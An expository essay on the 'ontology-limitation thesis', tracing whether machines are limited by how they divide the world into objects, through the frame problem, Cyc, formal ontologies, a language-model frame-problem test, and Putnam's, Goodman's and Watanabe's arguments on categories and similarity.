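# The ontology-limitation thesis: are machines held back by how they divide the world into things?

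## What does the thesis claim?

The ontology-limitation thesis is the view that limits in how machines represent objects, properties and relations make the machines reason badly and prevent people from fully understanding or controlling them. A machine's ontology here means the kinds of things, properties and relations it can represent. For example, a warehouse program may represent boxes, shelves, weights and the relation of one box lying on another, but not puddles, so it cannot infer anything from the presence of a puddle. According to the thesis, machines in general are limited in a similar way, and more speed or data will not remove the limits.

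Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over the idea since the 1960s, first about programs whose categories people wrote by hand and later about neural networks, which learn their categories from data. The two work so differently that a fact about one is often irrelevant to the other.

### A cup, a table and a spill

Take a cup of coffee on a table. A programmer who works in logic starts with symbols, marks that stand for things: c for the cup, t for the table, k for the coffee. Use is what ties the mark to the thing. For Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), an early statement of the symbolic approach to AI, a symbolic expression designates an object if a system that has the expression can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The programmer then writes statements about the scene at moment 1:

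Cup(c), Table(t), Liquid(k), On(c, t, 1), In(k, c, 1)

and a rule that covers every case of a type:

For all x, y and n: if Liquid(x), In(x, y, n) and Tips(y, n), then not In(x, y, n+1).

Suppose somebody knocks the cup over. From Tips(c, 1), the program derives that the coffee is no longer in the cup at moment 2, but it cannot derive where the coffee went. Adding another rule will not quite fix this, because k was one thing in one place before the spill, and now some of it is a puddle, some is dripping off the edge and some has soaked into a newspaper. *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers*, a formal theory of containers and their contents, assumes objects that nobody can create or destroy and that never overlap or form part of one another. This assumption suits solid things but, according to the paper, works much less well for liquids. Pat Hayes argued in *Re: Question about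 ontology*, a message to a web-standards mailing list, that an adequate account of moving liquid has to distinguish a liquid object (whatever fills a certain place, such as the puddle) from a piece of liquid (a particular quantity, wherever it goes). Adding this distinction changes the ontology. Even On(c, t, 1) involves a choice, since a table supports a cup in a different way than a rack does, as Pomarlan and Bateman point out in *Embodied Functional Relations*.

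A neural network deals with the scene without any such statements. It is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers x and computes a new list

h = f(Wx + b)

where W and b hold adjustable numbers and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b in small steps to shrink the error in the final output. Given a photograph of the cup, a middle layer might hold the list, or vector, (0.8, 0, 0.1, …), and given a photograph of the spill, (0.7, 0, 2.4, …). These numbers are invented, but real ones look no more informative. Nobody labels the third entry "spilt". It may rise whenever liquid is outside a container, or it may rise for wet roads too, or the information may lie in a combination of several hundred entries. Researchers use the word feature for a direction, neuron or pattern in this activity that they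 treat as one unit of meaning. The vector is a representation of the spill if it stands for the spill and later layers use it in their computation.

A network has to acquire binding, the ability to keep track of which property belongs to which object and which object fills which role in a relation. Logic has this built in, since the order of the symbols distinguishes On(c, t, 1) from On(t, c, 1). But if a network represented a red cup on a white table by adding the vectors for red, cup, white and table, a white cup on a red table would produce exactly the same sum. To predict the spill, a system also needs a world model, a part that represents how its surroundings are arranged and how they change. In the logical program, the world model consists of the statements and the rule, which anyone can read.

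### Two ambiguous words

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Engineers borrowed the word, and Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, defines their sense of it as a designed set of classes, attributes and relationships for modelling a real or imagined domain. Both senses are still in use. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) moves from the philosophical sense to an "applied ontology" of work activities, in which each specialised type inherits the properties of the more general one unless somebody overrides them.

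The thesis concerns ontologies in the engineers' sense, which are judged by how useful they are, whereas ontologies in the philosophers' sense are judged by whether they are true. It also extends the term to categories that a network learns without anyone designing them. In *Ontologies and Representations of Matter*, Ernest Davis (2010) compares five ways to describe matter by how easy they make reasoning, and leaves the question of its true ontology to physicists. A molecule-by-molecule description of coffee is correct, but it makes it very hard to derive that coffee sits still in a motionless cup. Davis also found that nearly all of the eleven test problems could in principle be expressed in any of the five ontologies, but the ontologies differed in how naturally they expressed the problems and how much a program could then do with them. So a bad ontology may make a conclusion harder to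 derive without making it impossible, a possibility that the word "limitation" tends to hide.

The term "symbolic system" is more ambiguous. In the narrow sense it means rule-based AI, for which people often have to build the knowledge base explicitly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contrasts such systems with machine learning, which works from large amounts of data without explicitly specified rules. In the broad sense it means anything that manipulates symbols, which includes every digital computer, even one running a neural network. Newell and Simon's "physical symbol system" has elements of both senses. It is an instance of a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other machine can, but they insisted that their hypothesis about intelligence went beyond universality to a specific claim about architecture.

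In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus attribute some of the early confidence in rule-based AI to a confusion between two kinds of symbols. Turing machines manipulate symbols and can compute anything computable, so many researchers concluded that logic could capture everything intelligible. But a Turing machine's zeros and ones have no interpretation, while the symbols of rule-based AI stand for things such as cups and tables. Critics can make the same mistake by concluding that computers as such fail because written rules about cups do.

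### Three versions, and a further claim

The hand-written version of the thesis is that no set of categories and rules that people write down in advance is enough for reasoning about ordinary, open-ended situations. Its main author is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that everyday understanding rests on skills and context that do not break up into context-free facts. Evidence against this version would be a written knowledge base that handled everyday situations its writers had not foreseen, without their adding categories later. One partial success is *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010), which derives in formal logic that someone can pour liquid from one container into another, given only rough information about shapes and motions. But it covers only one situation, which Davis chose beforehand.

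The any-program version of the thesis is that no computer program, including one that learns, can come to represent a kind of thing, property or relation that its starting categories do not already contain, at least implicitly. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base their argument for this version on affordances, the uses or obstacles that an object offers to a particular agent with particular goals. They conclude that no system equivalent to a universal Turing machine can fully attain general intelligence.

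A single program that acquired a new category would refute this version, while failures by particular programs, however many, support it only weakly. The word "implicitly" makes this version hard to test. Whatever a program produces follows from its code, its inputs and any random numbers it draws, so a defender can always say afterwards that the new category was implicit from the start. On that reading, no observation could refute the any-program version, but it also wouldn't rule out anything a machine might do. A test therefore has to specify beforehand what the starting categories contain.

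The learned version of the thesis is that the representations neural networks acquire in training do not capture objects, properties and relations well enough for reliable reasoning beyond cases like those in the training data. Much of the thinking behind it comes from the late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that intelligence has to work out how to divide the world into objects and cannot take the division as given. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith granted that learning systems do better than rule-based ones for this reason, but denied that they would reach general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extends the argument to language models in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, arguing that they learn from text in which people have already divided the world into objects.

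To gather evidence against the learned version, researchers would need to find internal states that track objects and relations, show by altering those states that the network's answers depend on them, and see correct answers on combinations absent from training. Answers alone are limited evidence either way. Dreyfus and Dreyfus note that when a network makes an unexpected association, one can equally say that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different definition of the type all along.

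The further claim that people cannot reliably understand or control a system with such limits needs its own argument. Hand-written ontologies are narrow, but they are the easiest to inspect because people wrote them. A machine that modelled everything as quantum fields and never grouped the fields into cups and tables would have a more detailed picture of the world than any person has, but would be much harder to instruct. The obstacle there is ontology mismatch, which occurs when a person's categories and a machine's do not map cleanly onto each other. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth states the worry as a conditional. If nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into a system's ontology at all, then full value alignment, in which the system pursues everything people care about, is ruled out. A system with foreign categories that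 people could still reliably predict and correct would count against the further claim.

Some work in Dreyfus's tradition cannot be tested this way. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a reading of machine learning through Martin Heidegger's philosophy, attributes certain failures to the fact that nothing is at stake for an AI system. It offers this as an "ontological diagnosis" (in the philosophers' sense), not as a rival to causal explanations such as unbalanced data or a badly chosen objective. Such a diagnosis may be illuminating, but a list of machine errors cannot confirm it.

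### How fundamental is "fundamental"?

People who call these limits fundamental may mean any of three things, and the differences are large.

Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A cleverer design or a larger dataset cannot overcome that limit. The version of the thesis that covers any possible program needs a result this strong.

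A limit may instead apply to only one architecture. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about the perceptron, an early neural network with a single trainable layer. They showed that it could not compute parity (whether the number of lit points on its input grid is odd or even) without an impractically large number of elementary detectors. The proofs were correct but did not apply to networks with more layers. Many researchers still took them as the end of neural networks, and according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the field had shrunk to a few poorly funded projects by 1970.

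Or the limit may lie only in present training. The architecture could hold the right representation, but the data, the objective or the random starting point did not lead to it. Retraining can remove a limit of this kind. For example, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on family relationships, and from some random starting weights, a few of its units came to roughly track generation and nationality. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report calculations suggesting that, from other starting weights, the network learned the same associations without obviously using those features.

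Papert had already made this point against Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert granted that Dreyfus had some insight into the crudeness of simple models of behaviour, but replied that the analysis would be relevant to what robots can do only if computers had to conform to those models, which they do not. This is a sound objection to inferring the any-program version of the thesis from the hand-written version, but it doesn't show that written descriptions will work. Minsky and Papert were less careful with their own result, if Dreyfus and Dreyfus are right that the perceptron book suggested much more than it demonstrated.

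### Does a network have an ontology at all?

The learned version takes for granted that there is something in a network to call its ontology. Much talk of ontologies in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, seems to rest on a picture of thought in two stages. An abstraction stage O turns raw input x into objects and relations. A reasoning stage R combines these with beliefs and goals and selects an action, so that the whole system computes

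F(x) = R(O(x)).

The picture loosely requires only that somebody could write F in this form, but a strict reading requires the network's actual sequence of steps to divide into two stages, abstraction and then something equivalent to symbolic reasoning.

The two-stage picture comes from how thinking feels from the inside, which is weak evidence about trained networks. In an image classifier, early layers respond to edges and later ones to shapes and then to whole objects. The last layers may go on filtering as the first ones did, with no point where perception ends and inference begins. Or there may be several places to divide the network, each yielding a different ontology, and no reason to call one of them the network's own. And if the conditions on what counts as reasoning are loose enough, every function can be split into two stages, so the statement that a network has an ontology carries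 no information. Dreyfus and Dreyfus encountered a version of this problem in the 1980s. One can always describe a unit in a simple trained network as detecting some set of input patterns, invent a name for the set and call it a feature. After the network is trained on one more example, some units may detect something else.

Wentworth's "gooder regulator" theorem gives conditions under which a system's summary of its observations is equivalent to the correct probabilities for the state of the world. The system must summarise its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face, keep no superfluous information, and then perform optimally. Ordinary training does not impose these conditions, so the theorem leaves open whether a separable world model forms inside an actual network.

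The two-stage picture can still be useful as an approximation if one watches what it leaves out, and many alignment researchers have future systems in mind, not every network now running. But the better replies give up the two stages and define an ontology without any cut. If a learner explains its data with hidden variables, its ontology is those variables and their relations to one another and to the data. On this account, the important division is the one within the system's model. If the cup and the coffee can each be in ten places, a system can track two variables with ten values each, or a hundred combinations. Tracking the two variables separately is called a factored representation, and it lets the system apply what it learned about cups to a spill it has never encountered.

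On a still weaker definition, a system has an ontology if it can distinguish one thing from another. A light sensor that switches a wire between low and high voltage would then have an ontology with two categories. Networks obviously have ontologies by this definition, so the dispute becomes how rich an ontology the evidence supports ascribing to a particular network. That depends on which distinctions the network draws, whether later computation uses them, and whether its categories include cups and spills.

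## Why did hand-written descriptions of the world break down?

The written program for the coffee spill also lacks a rule for what stays the same from one moment to the next. It contains the statement On(c, t, 1), which puts the cup on the table at moment 1, and a rule for what happens to the coffee when the cup tips. It cannot derive from these whether the cup is still on the table at moment 2. A person would assume that it is, unless it rolled off, but the program needs that assumption written in. John McCarthy and Pat Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. They ran into it while trying to prove that someone could look up a number, dial it and get into a conversation. To complete the proof, they had to add the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

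### What an action leaves alone

*The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules. After someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it has the new position. Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that A is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add what researchers call frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

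Two such statements are easy to write, but the number grows quickly. With 10 actions and 50 properties, there are 500 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes two properties, 20 statements describe what changes and 480 describe what doesn't, and an eleventh action adds about 48 more. In their textbook slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the total at roughly twice the number of pairs, since true properties have to stay true and false ones have to stay false. Somebody has to write down, for example, that an object keeps its colour when a person opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new prime minister.

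It would be much better to have one general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is reason to think it does. Classical logic cannot express this because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A rule with open-ended exceptions has to let new information remove conclusions. Anyone who learns that the object was moved into a pot of paint should give up the conclusion that it kept its colour. In the 1980s researchers developed logics that permit this, but these had their own problems. In an example that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a victim. A naive default logic permitted an outcome in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim lived.

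### One axiom for each property

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, proposed what the subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". Instead of going through the actions and listing what each leaves alone, the programmer goes through the properties and lists everything that can change each one. Write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Brachman and Levesque's example is the property of being broken. In a simplified form, with only one way for a thing to break, the axiom is:

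Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡
[a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)]
∨ [Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x)]

An object x is broken after an action exactly when the action was dropping x and x is fragile, or when x was already broken and the action was not repairing x. This is a successor-state axiom. In every such axiom, a property holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false.

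Suppose a cup is whole and somebody paints it. Painting is not dropping, and the cup was not broken before, so neither condition holds and the program derives that the cup is still whole. Nobody had to write a statement about paint and breakage. In the example with 500 pairs, the program now needs 50 successor-state axioms, 10 axioms for when each action is possible, and some statements that differently named actions are different. The axioms stay short as long as few actions affect any one property.

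Reiter's simple version requires every action to have a definite outcome, and the underlying formalism cannot represent simultaneous actions or continuous ones such as pouring. Other researchers have extended it or found alternatives. Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved" and no longer seriously obstructs even researchers who work strictly in logic.

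The solution works only if the author has listed every way in which a thing can break. The axiom above omits pouring boiling water into a cold glass, so a program using it will derive that the glass survives. The deduction is valid, but the author's list is incomplete. An early solution within ordinary logic, *monotonic solution of the frame problem*, suggested that the ultimate limit may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which properties in a given domain.

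### How does a system know what matters?

Philosophers, especially Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, adopted the term "frame problem" for a wider puzzle. Shanahan explains it with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. The robot has stored thousands of facts, including the room temperature, the date and the colour of the teapot, and has to decide which to revise. Moving the cup changes its location but not the teapot's colour. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon's location changes too. Most rule-based programs update only the facts that bear directly on the task, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. This takes little computation, but the program may fail to record that the spoon has moved.

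Faster searching would not remove the puzzle. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the question. What is relevant also depends on the task. For a robot making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while for a robot cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now free. Fodor argued that no one can set a boundary in advance around what might be relevant. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) defines the frame problem in this wide sense, as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magical powers adapts to what is relevant in its context. Fodor also asked which properties one may count when claiming that most of them stay the same, which leads to the question of whether any set of categories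 is the right one.

Dreyfus thought the puzzle doomed the whole approach. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) recounts that Marvin Minsky expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give machines common sense. Dreyfus replied that the program would not know which facts mattered at a given moment, and that storing them was never the difficulty. Minsky's remedy was a data structure called a frame (a different use of the word). A frame for a birthday party lists the facts that usually matter at one, such as cake and presents, with a default value for each.

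But before a program can use this frame, it has to recognise that it is at a birthday party. If it does this by checking features, it has to know which ones to check. That depends on a broader context, which the program can only recognise using another frame, and so on without end. *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) illustrates this regress with bets on horses. A programmer can list a horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's record. On some days the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood also matter. The programmer can add those, but then has to add a rule for when to consider them.

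According to Dreyfus, the programs of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the regress only because they ran in "micro-worlds", artificial settings whose designers had chosen in advance the few features that could matter, and nobody managed to extend them to everyday life. People avoid it, Dreyfus held, because they never start from a stock of neutral facts. Someone who has learned their way around a city doesn't consult a list, because what they have learned is part of how the streets look to them. Dreyfus made the same criticism of machines without stored descriptions. Rodney Brooks built robots that kept checking their sensors and had no internal model, and Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game by responding to what things were for. Both, in Dreyfus's words, "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem, because their designers had again decided in advance what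 could be relevant.

The regress argument, however, rests on the weak premise that a program can recognise a context only by using a broader context to select features. A recognition mechanism could respond directly to its input without consulting any further description, which would end the regress. It would sometimes pick the wrong context, but people make mistakes of this kind too. McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee the results of their actions even when they have all the information, as chess beginners do. Anything that reasons in limited time has to stop somewhere, and it can be rational to stop before checking everything.

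Fodor answered that this does not explain where to stop. That is true, but the argument was supposed to show that no stopping rule could exist, and there may be one that nobody has explained yet. Papert had made a similar complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of treating an inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none exists. Dreyfus's argument is stronger as a claim about labour. If human writers have to supply both the categories and the cues for relevance, they have to foresee what will matter, and for everyday life they would never finish the list.

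### Forty years of writing down common sense

Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes four decades of work by a team of about 50, or 2,000 person-years, which produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Most of them are general rules of thumb. To find out what to write, the team read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were changed to "roof", it would refer to the barn. So the team recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalised as far as they safely could, recording that animals have heads, normally one each, and keep the same head for life.

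The Cyc team would have needed about a hundred million rules to record separately that moose are not mice, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they pointed Cyc to the Linnaean classification and wrote one general rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

Lenat and Marcus use the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step to show how such a system reasons. The description of the scene doesn't mention smiling, but the system can infer that the person is smiling. Its axioms include that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of loved ones make people happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time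 until it reaches a contradiction after several steps. These steps also explain the answer. Because each axiom holds only by default, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

Cyc can also weigh arguments against each other. If most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque, Cyc uses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred from Vitoria mainly speaks Basque. It separates statements that would otherwise conflict into about 10,000 named contexts, so that Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real world. In a project by Lenat's company Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine, Cyc searched for biological chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. The intermediate steps in such a chain included predictions, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level,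 that researchers could check against patient records.

The greatest technical difficulty was speed. Cyc's language can express nested hopes and beliefs, but general deduction in such an expressive language is extremely slow. Lenat's team therefore wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can establish in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, until they noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

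Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge often isn't deep and broad enough, and that its language ability and speed are often inadequate. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. Larger teams generally got less done in total than smaller ones.

Cyc is partial evidence against the hand-written version of the thesis. It can answer trillions of questions that nobody anticipated, such as how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had. But the team kept extending Cyc's vocabulary and reasoners, and Lenat and Marcus report no measure of how well it performs without such additions. Four decades of unfinished work suggest that the task takes too much work to be practical, though they don't prove it impossible.

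### Written ontologies that work

Specialists who need to agree on terms have had much more success. *Making AI Meaningful Again* (Landgrebe and Barry Smith, 2019) cites the Gene Ontology. Ontologies such as this gave biologists a controlled vocabulary for the many new types of entity they were discovering after the Human Genome Project. About 300 projects build on Basic Formal Ontology, a short list of very general categories such as object and process. If two databases both classify a heart as an object and a heartbeat as a process, a program can combine their data without confusing the two.

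The frame problem in the wide sense hardly arises in such work. A biologist decides which question to ask and which data bear on it, and the ontology only has to ensure that a term means the same thing in both databases. If someone discovers a new kind of molecule, curators can add a term for it.

These ontologies are usually written in a language that limits what they can express. The Web Ontology Language, a common standard, can express relations between two things but not among three, and it is poor at handling data that change over time. In the 1980s Hayes proposed to capture everyday physics with about 10,000 predicates in full first-order logic. Landgrebe and Smith argue that getting answers from such a theory in real time requires cutting the logic down to a fragment too weak for the purpose.

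Landgrebe and Smith also describe their own commercial system, which checks about 70,000 bills a year for car-glass repairs. It uses neural networks to help parse the text, and hand-written ontologies of repairs and insurance rules to compare each bill with the standard that applies. The system checks a bill in a quarter of a second, while a mechanic needs 7 to 10 minutes. Its error rate is below 0.3%, compared with 0.5% for the best human, partly because it detects bills it cannot interpret and passes them to a person. Each new domain needs its own system, and Landgrebe and Smith do not present the method as a route to general intelligence, which they argue elsewhere is out of reach for machines.

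### What language models change

Landgrebe and Smith thought that neural networks could not work out what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", because doing so takes knowledge of the world. Language models now routinely resolve such sentences, including the one about the horse and the barn, although nobody gave them a list of what has a head and what has a roof. They learned these regularities from text, which removes most of the labour that Cyc required.

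The success of systems that learn from text does not refute the hand-written version of the thesis, because nobody wrote their categories down. It also fits Dreyfus's view that a sense of relevance comes from experience, although he had bodily experience in mind, not text. Learning may not solve the wider frame problem, however. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) uses Dreyfus's argument against the theory that minds work by constantly predicting their input, and suggests that some of the difficulties are more acute for that theory.

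*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 models on a frame problem. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including an old café, a broken-down car, a block of flats that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to separate the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore, then revise the plan when the path near the café closes and the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. Each model answered five times, for up to 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, the other three commercial models scored between 41 and 47, and the small open models scored between 0 and 28.

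The large models evidently did much better than the small ones, but this was only one exercise. GPT-4o, itself one of the models tested, was the only grader, and Oka acknowledges that nobody has compared its marks with human ones. Oka also suggests that slight differences in wording may explain why two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 28 and 19. The prompt includes no map, so the answers can't be checked against a correct route.

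More importantly, the prompt is a micro-world of the kind Dreyfus described. Oka chose the ten facts, and a model only had to sort them. The robot in the kitchen has a harder task because nobody has listed the spoon for it. A closer test would give the model a real errand whose outcome depends on something the prompt leaves out, such as the library being shut on Mondays.

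## Is there one right way to divide the world into things?

Most of the trouble with hand-written descriptions so far has been the labour they require. Cyc's writers never finished theirs. Brian Cantwell Smith thought such a description could never be finished, because the world does not consist of ready-made objects and properties to list. Without some claim of this kind, the ontology-limitation thesis amounts to little more than the complaint that too few people were available to write the descriptions.

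The claim that there is no one right way to divide the world into things can mean that several divisions are correct, or that every division omits something that somebody will need. The first reading is much easier to defend, but machines would be held back only if the second were true.

### Three objects or seven

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a world of just three individuals, a, b and c, and asked how many objects it holds. The obvious answer, which Putnam associated with the logician Rudolf Carnap, is three. Some Polish logicians, however, worked with a theory in which any two things have a sum, a further object that has both of them as parts. By their count, the same world holds seven objects:

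a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c

Marvan (2016), in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, converts one count into the other with the rule that n individuals make 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Each individual is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and the empty one is not an object. Ten individuals therefore make 1,023 objects.

Putnam held that it makes no sense to ask which count is right until somebody has chosen a way of counting. After that, the question has a factual answer, and anyone who counts in Carnap's way and gets four has made a mistake. Putnam objected to the idea that there is one world that people cut up differently, like dough under different cookie cutters, because it requires saying what the parts of the dough are. Anyone who lists seven parts is already using the Polish logicians' way of counting.

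Putnam described this as a choice between languages. Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, objects that it is a choice between theories. Two people can speak the same language, with the same word for "part of", while one asserts that any two things have a sum and the other denies it. The count rises to seven only if someone adds the claim about sums as an axiom. So the two may have an ordinary disagreement about what exists, and one of them may be wrong. Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, describes one camp of philosophers who think the coins in a person's pocket and the Eiffel Tower together make up an object, and another who think things make up an object only if they are fastened together.

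For a machine, it matters more that the two descriptions can be translated into each other. Suppose a is red and b is black. The Polish logician says that some object is partly red and partly black. Someone who counts only three objects denies this, but can describe the same situation by saying that there is a red object and another that is black. As Marvan points out, the shorter list leaves nothing out. A robot using it could do whatever a robot using the longer list could, though perhaps less conveniently.

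Physics has a less artificial case. In some models, physicists can rewrite a theory about fermions (matter particles, such as quarks) as one about bosons (such as photons) without changing any observable prediction. Marvan concludes that people sometimes choose how to describe what exists, but do not choose what exists. Putnam agrees in his later work.

Another of Putnam's examples is closer to the problem programs have. "There is too much coffee on the table" may refer to full mugs, a spill or bags of beans. No rule converts the number of mugs into the size of a puddle, so a program that represented coffee only by the mugful would miss the spill.

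### The ugly duckling theorem

One might hope to find the right categories by grouping things that are alike. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting what things have in common cannot do this. Take a cygnet and two ducklings, A and B, and suppose that the cygnet and duckling A hatched on Monday and duckling B on Tuesday. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each bird. If predicates that are true of exactly the same birds count as one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them:

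| Predicate | Cygnet | Duckling A | Duckling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |
| is a duckling | no | yes | yes |
| hatched on Monday | yes | yes | no |
| is a duckling if and only if it hatched on Tuesday | yes | no | yes |
| is a cygnet | yes | no | no |
| is a duckling that hatched on Monday | no | yes | no |
| hatched on Tuesday | no | no | yes |
| is a fish | no | no | no |

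The two ducklings share exactly two predicates, being birds and being ducklings. But the cygnet also shares exactly two with each duckling. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's general rule that among n things, every pair has 2ⁿ⁻² properties in common. With ten things, every pair shares 256 properties, however similar or different the two look.

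How many words a predicate takes to express depends on the language, so the fourth predicate in the table isn't a cheat just because it is long in English. Suppose people had a single word, "blick", for birds that are ducklings if and only if they hatched on Tuesday. They would have to define a duckling as a bird that is blick if and only if it hatched on Tuesday, and "duckling" would look contrived to them. Sider makes the same point in *Writing the Book of the World* with an invented word for anything that is either an electron or a cow.

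Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. If being a duckling counts for five and everything else for one, the two ducklings score six as a pair and the other pairs score two. If hatching on Monday counts for five instead, the cygnet and duckling A are the most alike, which would suit a breeder who vaccinates chicks at ten days old. The theorem shows that likeness depends on weights, not that it is an illusion. Counting shared properties cannot supply those weights, so they have to come from somebody's purposes or from the world itself. This applies to every creature or program that sorts things by likeness, including people.

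### Grue emeralds

Weights matter for prediction too. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined by the end of today and found to be green, or not examined by then and blue. Suppose jewellers have examined 100 emeralds, and all were green. Then all 100 were also grue, so the observations perfectly fit both the rule that all emeralds are green and the rule that all emeralds are grue. But an emerald that a jeweller first examines tomorrow will be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

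"Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions a date, but "green" can also be defined in a way that mentions one. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if examined by tonight and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined by tonight and bleen otherwise. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the emerald and the duckling as cases of a single theorem.

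Examining an emerald tomorrow will settle this dispute. If it is green, a version of "grue" whose deadline is next week will still fit every observation. Evidence can rule out these rival hypotheses one at a time, but there are always more, so a learner has to prefer some predicates to others before it can generalise.

Goodman answered that people are right to rely on "green" because they have used it successfully in past predictions. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, discusses a popular alternative. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. This identifies a difference, but someone who regarded grue as the basic colour might insist that the emerald would have stayed grue, and so would have been blue. We can reject that only if we already think that the emerald's greenness, rather than its grueness, stays fixed when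 we imagine it unexamined.

### The islands of Georgian Bay

Within AI, Smith developed most fully the idea that categories depend on interests. A review in the London Review of Books describes Smith's comparison of two pictures of Georgian Bay in Ontario. On a map, every island has a clear outline. In an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water, it is much harder to tell where an island ends, or even how many there are. In a passage quoted in drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, Smith says there is probably no determinate answer to whether a given outcrop counts as an island. Smith disliked calling this vagueness, because the bay itself is clear and has far more detail than the word "island" can capture.

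Smith uses the term "registration" for finding objects, properties and relations in such a scene. Smith writes in Scientific American that people's interests, culture and projects partly determine how they register the world, and that registering it in a relevant way is an achievement of intelligence. Suppose two rocks stand above the water with a ridge between them, 30 centimetres below the surface. A canoeist can paddle between them and correctly counts two islands. The skipper of a yacht that needs a metre and a half of water is also right to treat them as a single obstacle.

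A chartmaker could avoid the question by recording the height of the rock at every point instead of marking islands. A computer could then work out how many islands there are at any water level and where any boat could pass. This is a good reason to think that the facts themselves don't change with the sailor. But the chartmaker still has to choose what to record. The chart would be useless to someone who wants to know where birds nest, and even a skipper would have to turn its millions of heights into obstacles before steering by it.

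The problem also arises in ordinary databases. The review in the London Review of Books mentions a standard medical terminology that lists arteries as a kind of soft tissue, which is reasonable if soft tissue means everything except bone. A bulge in the aorta then counts as a disorder of soft tissue, which feels out of place.

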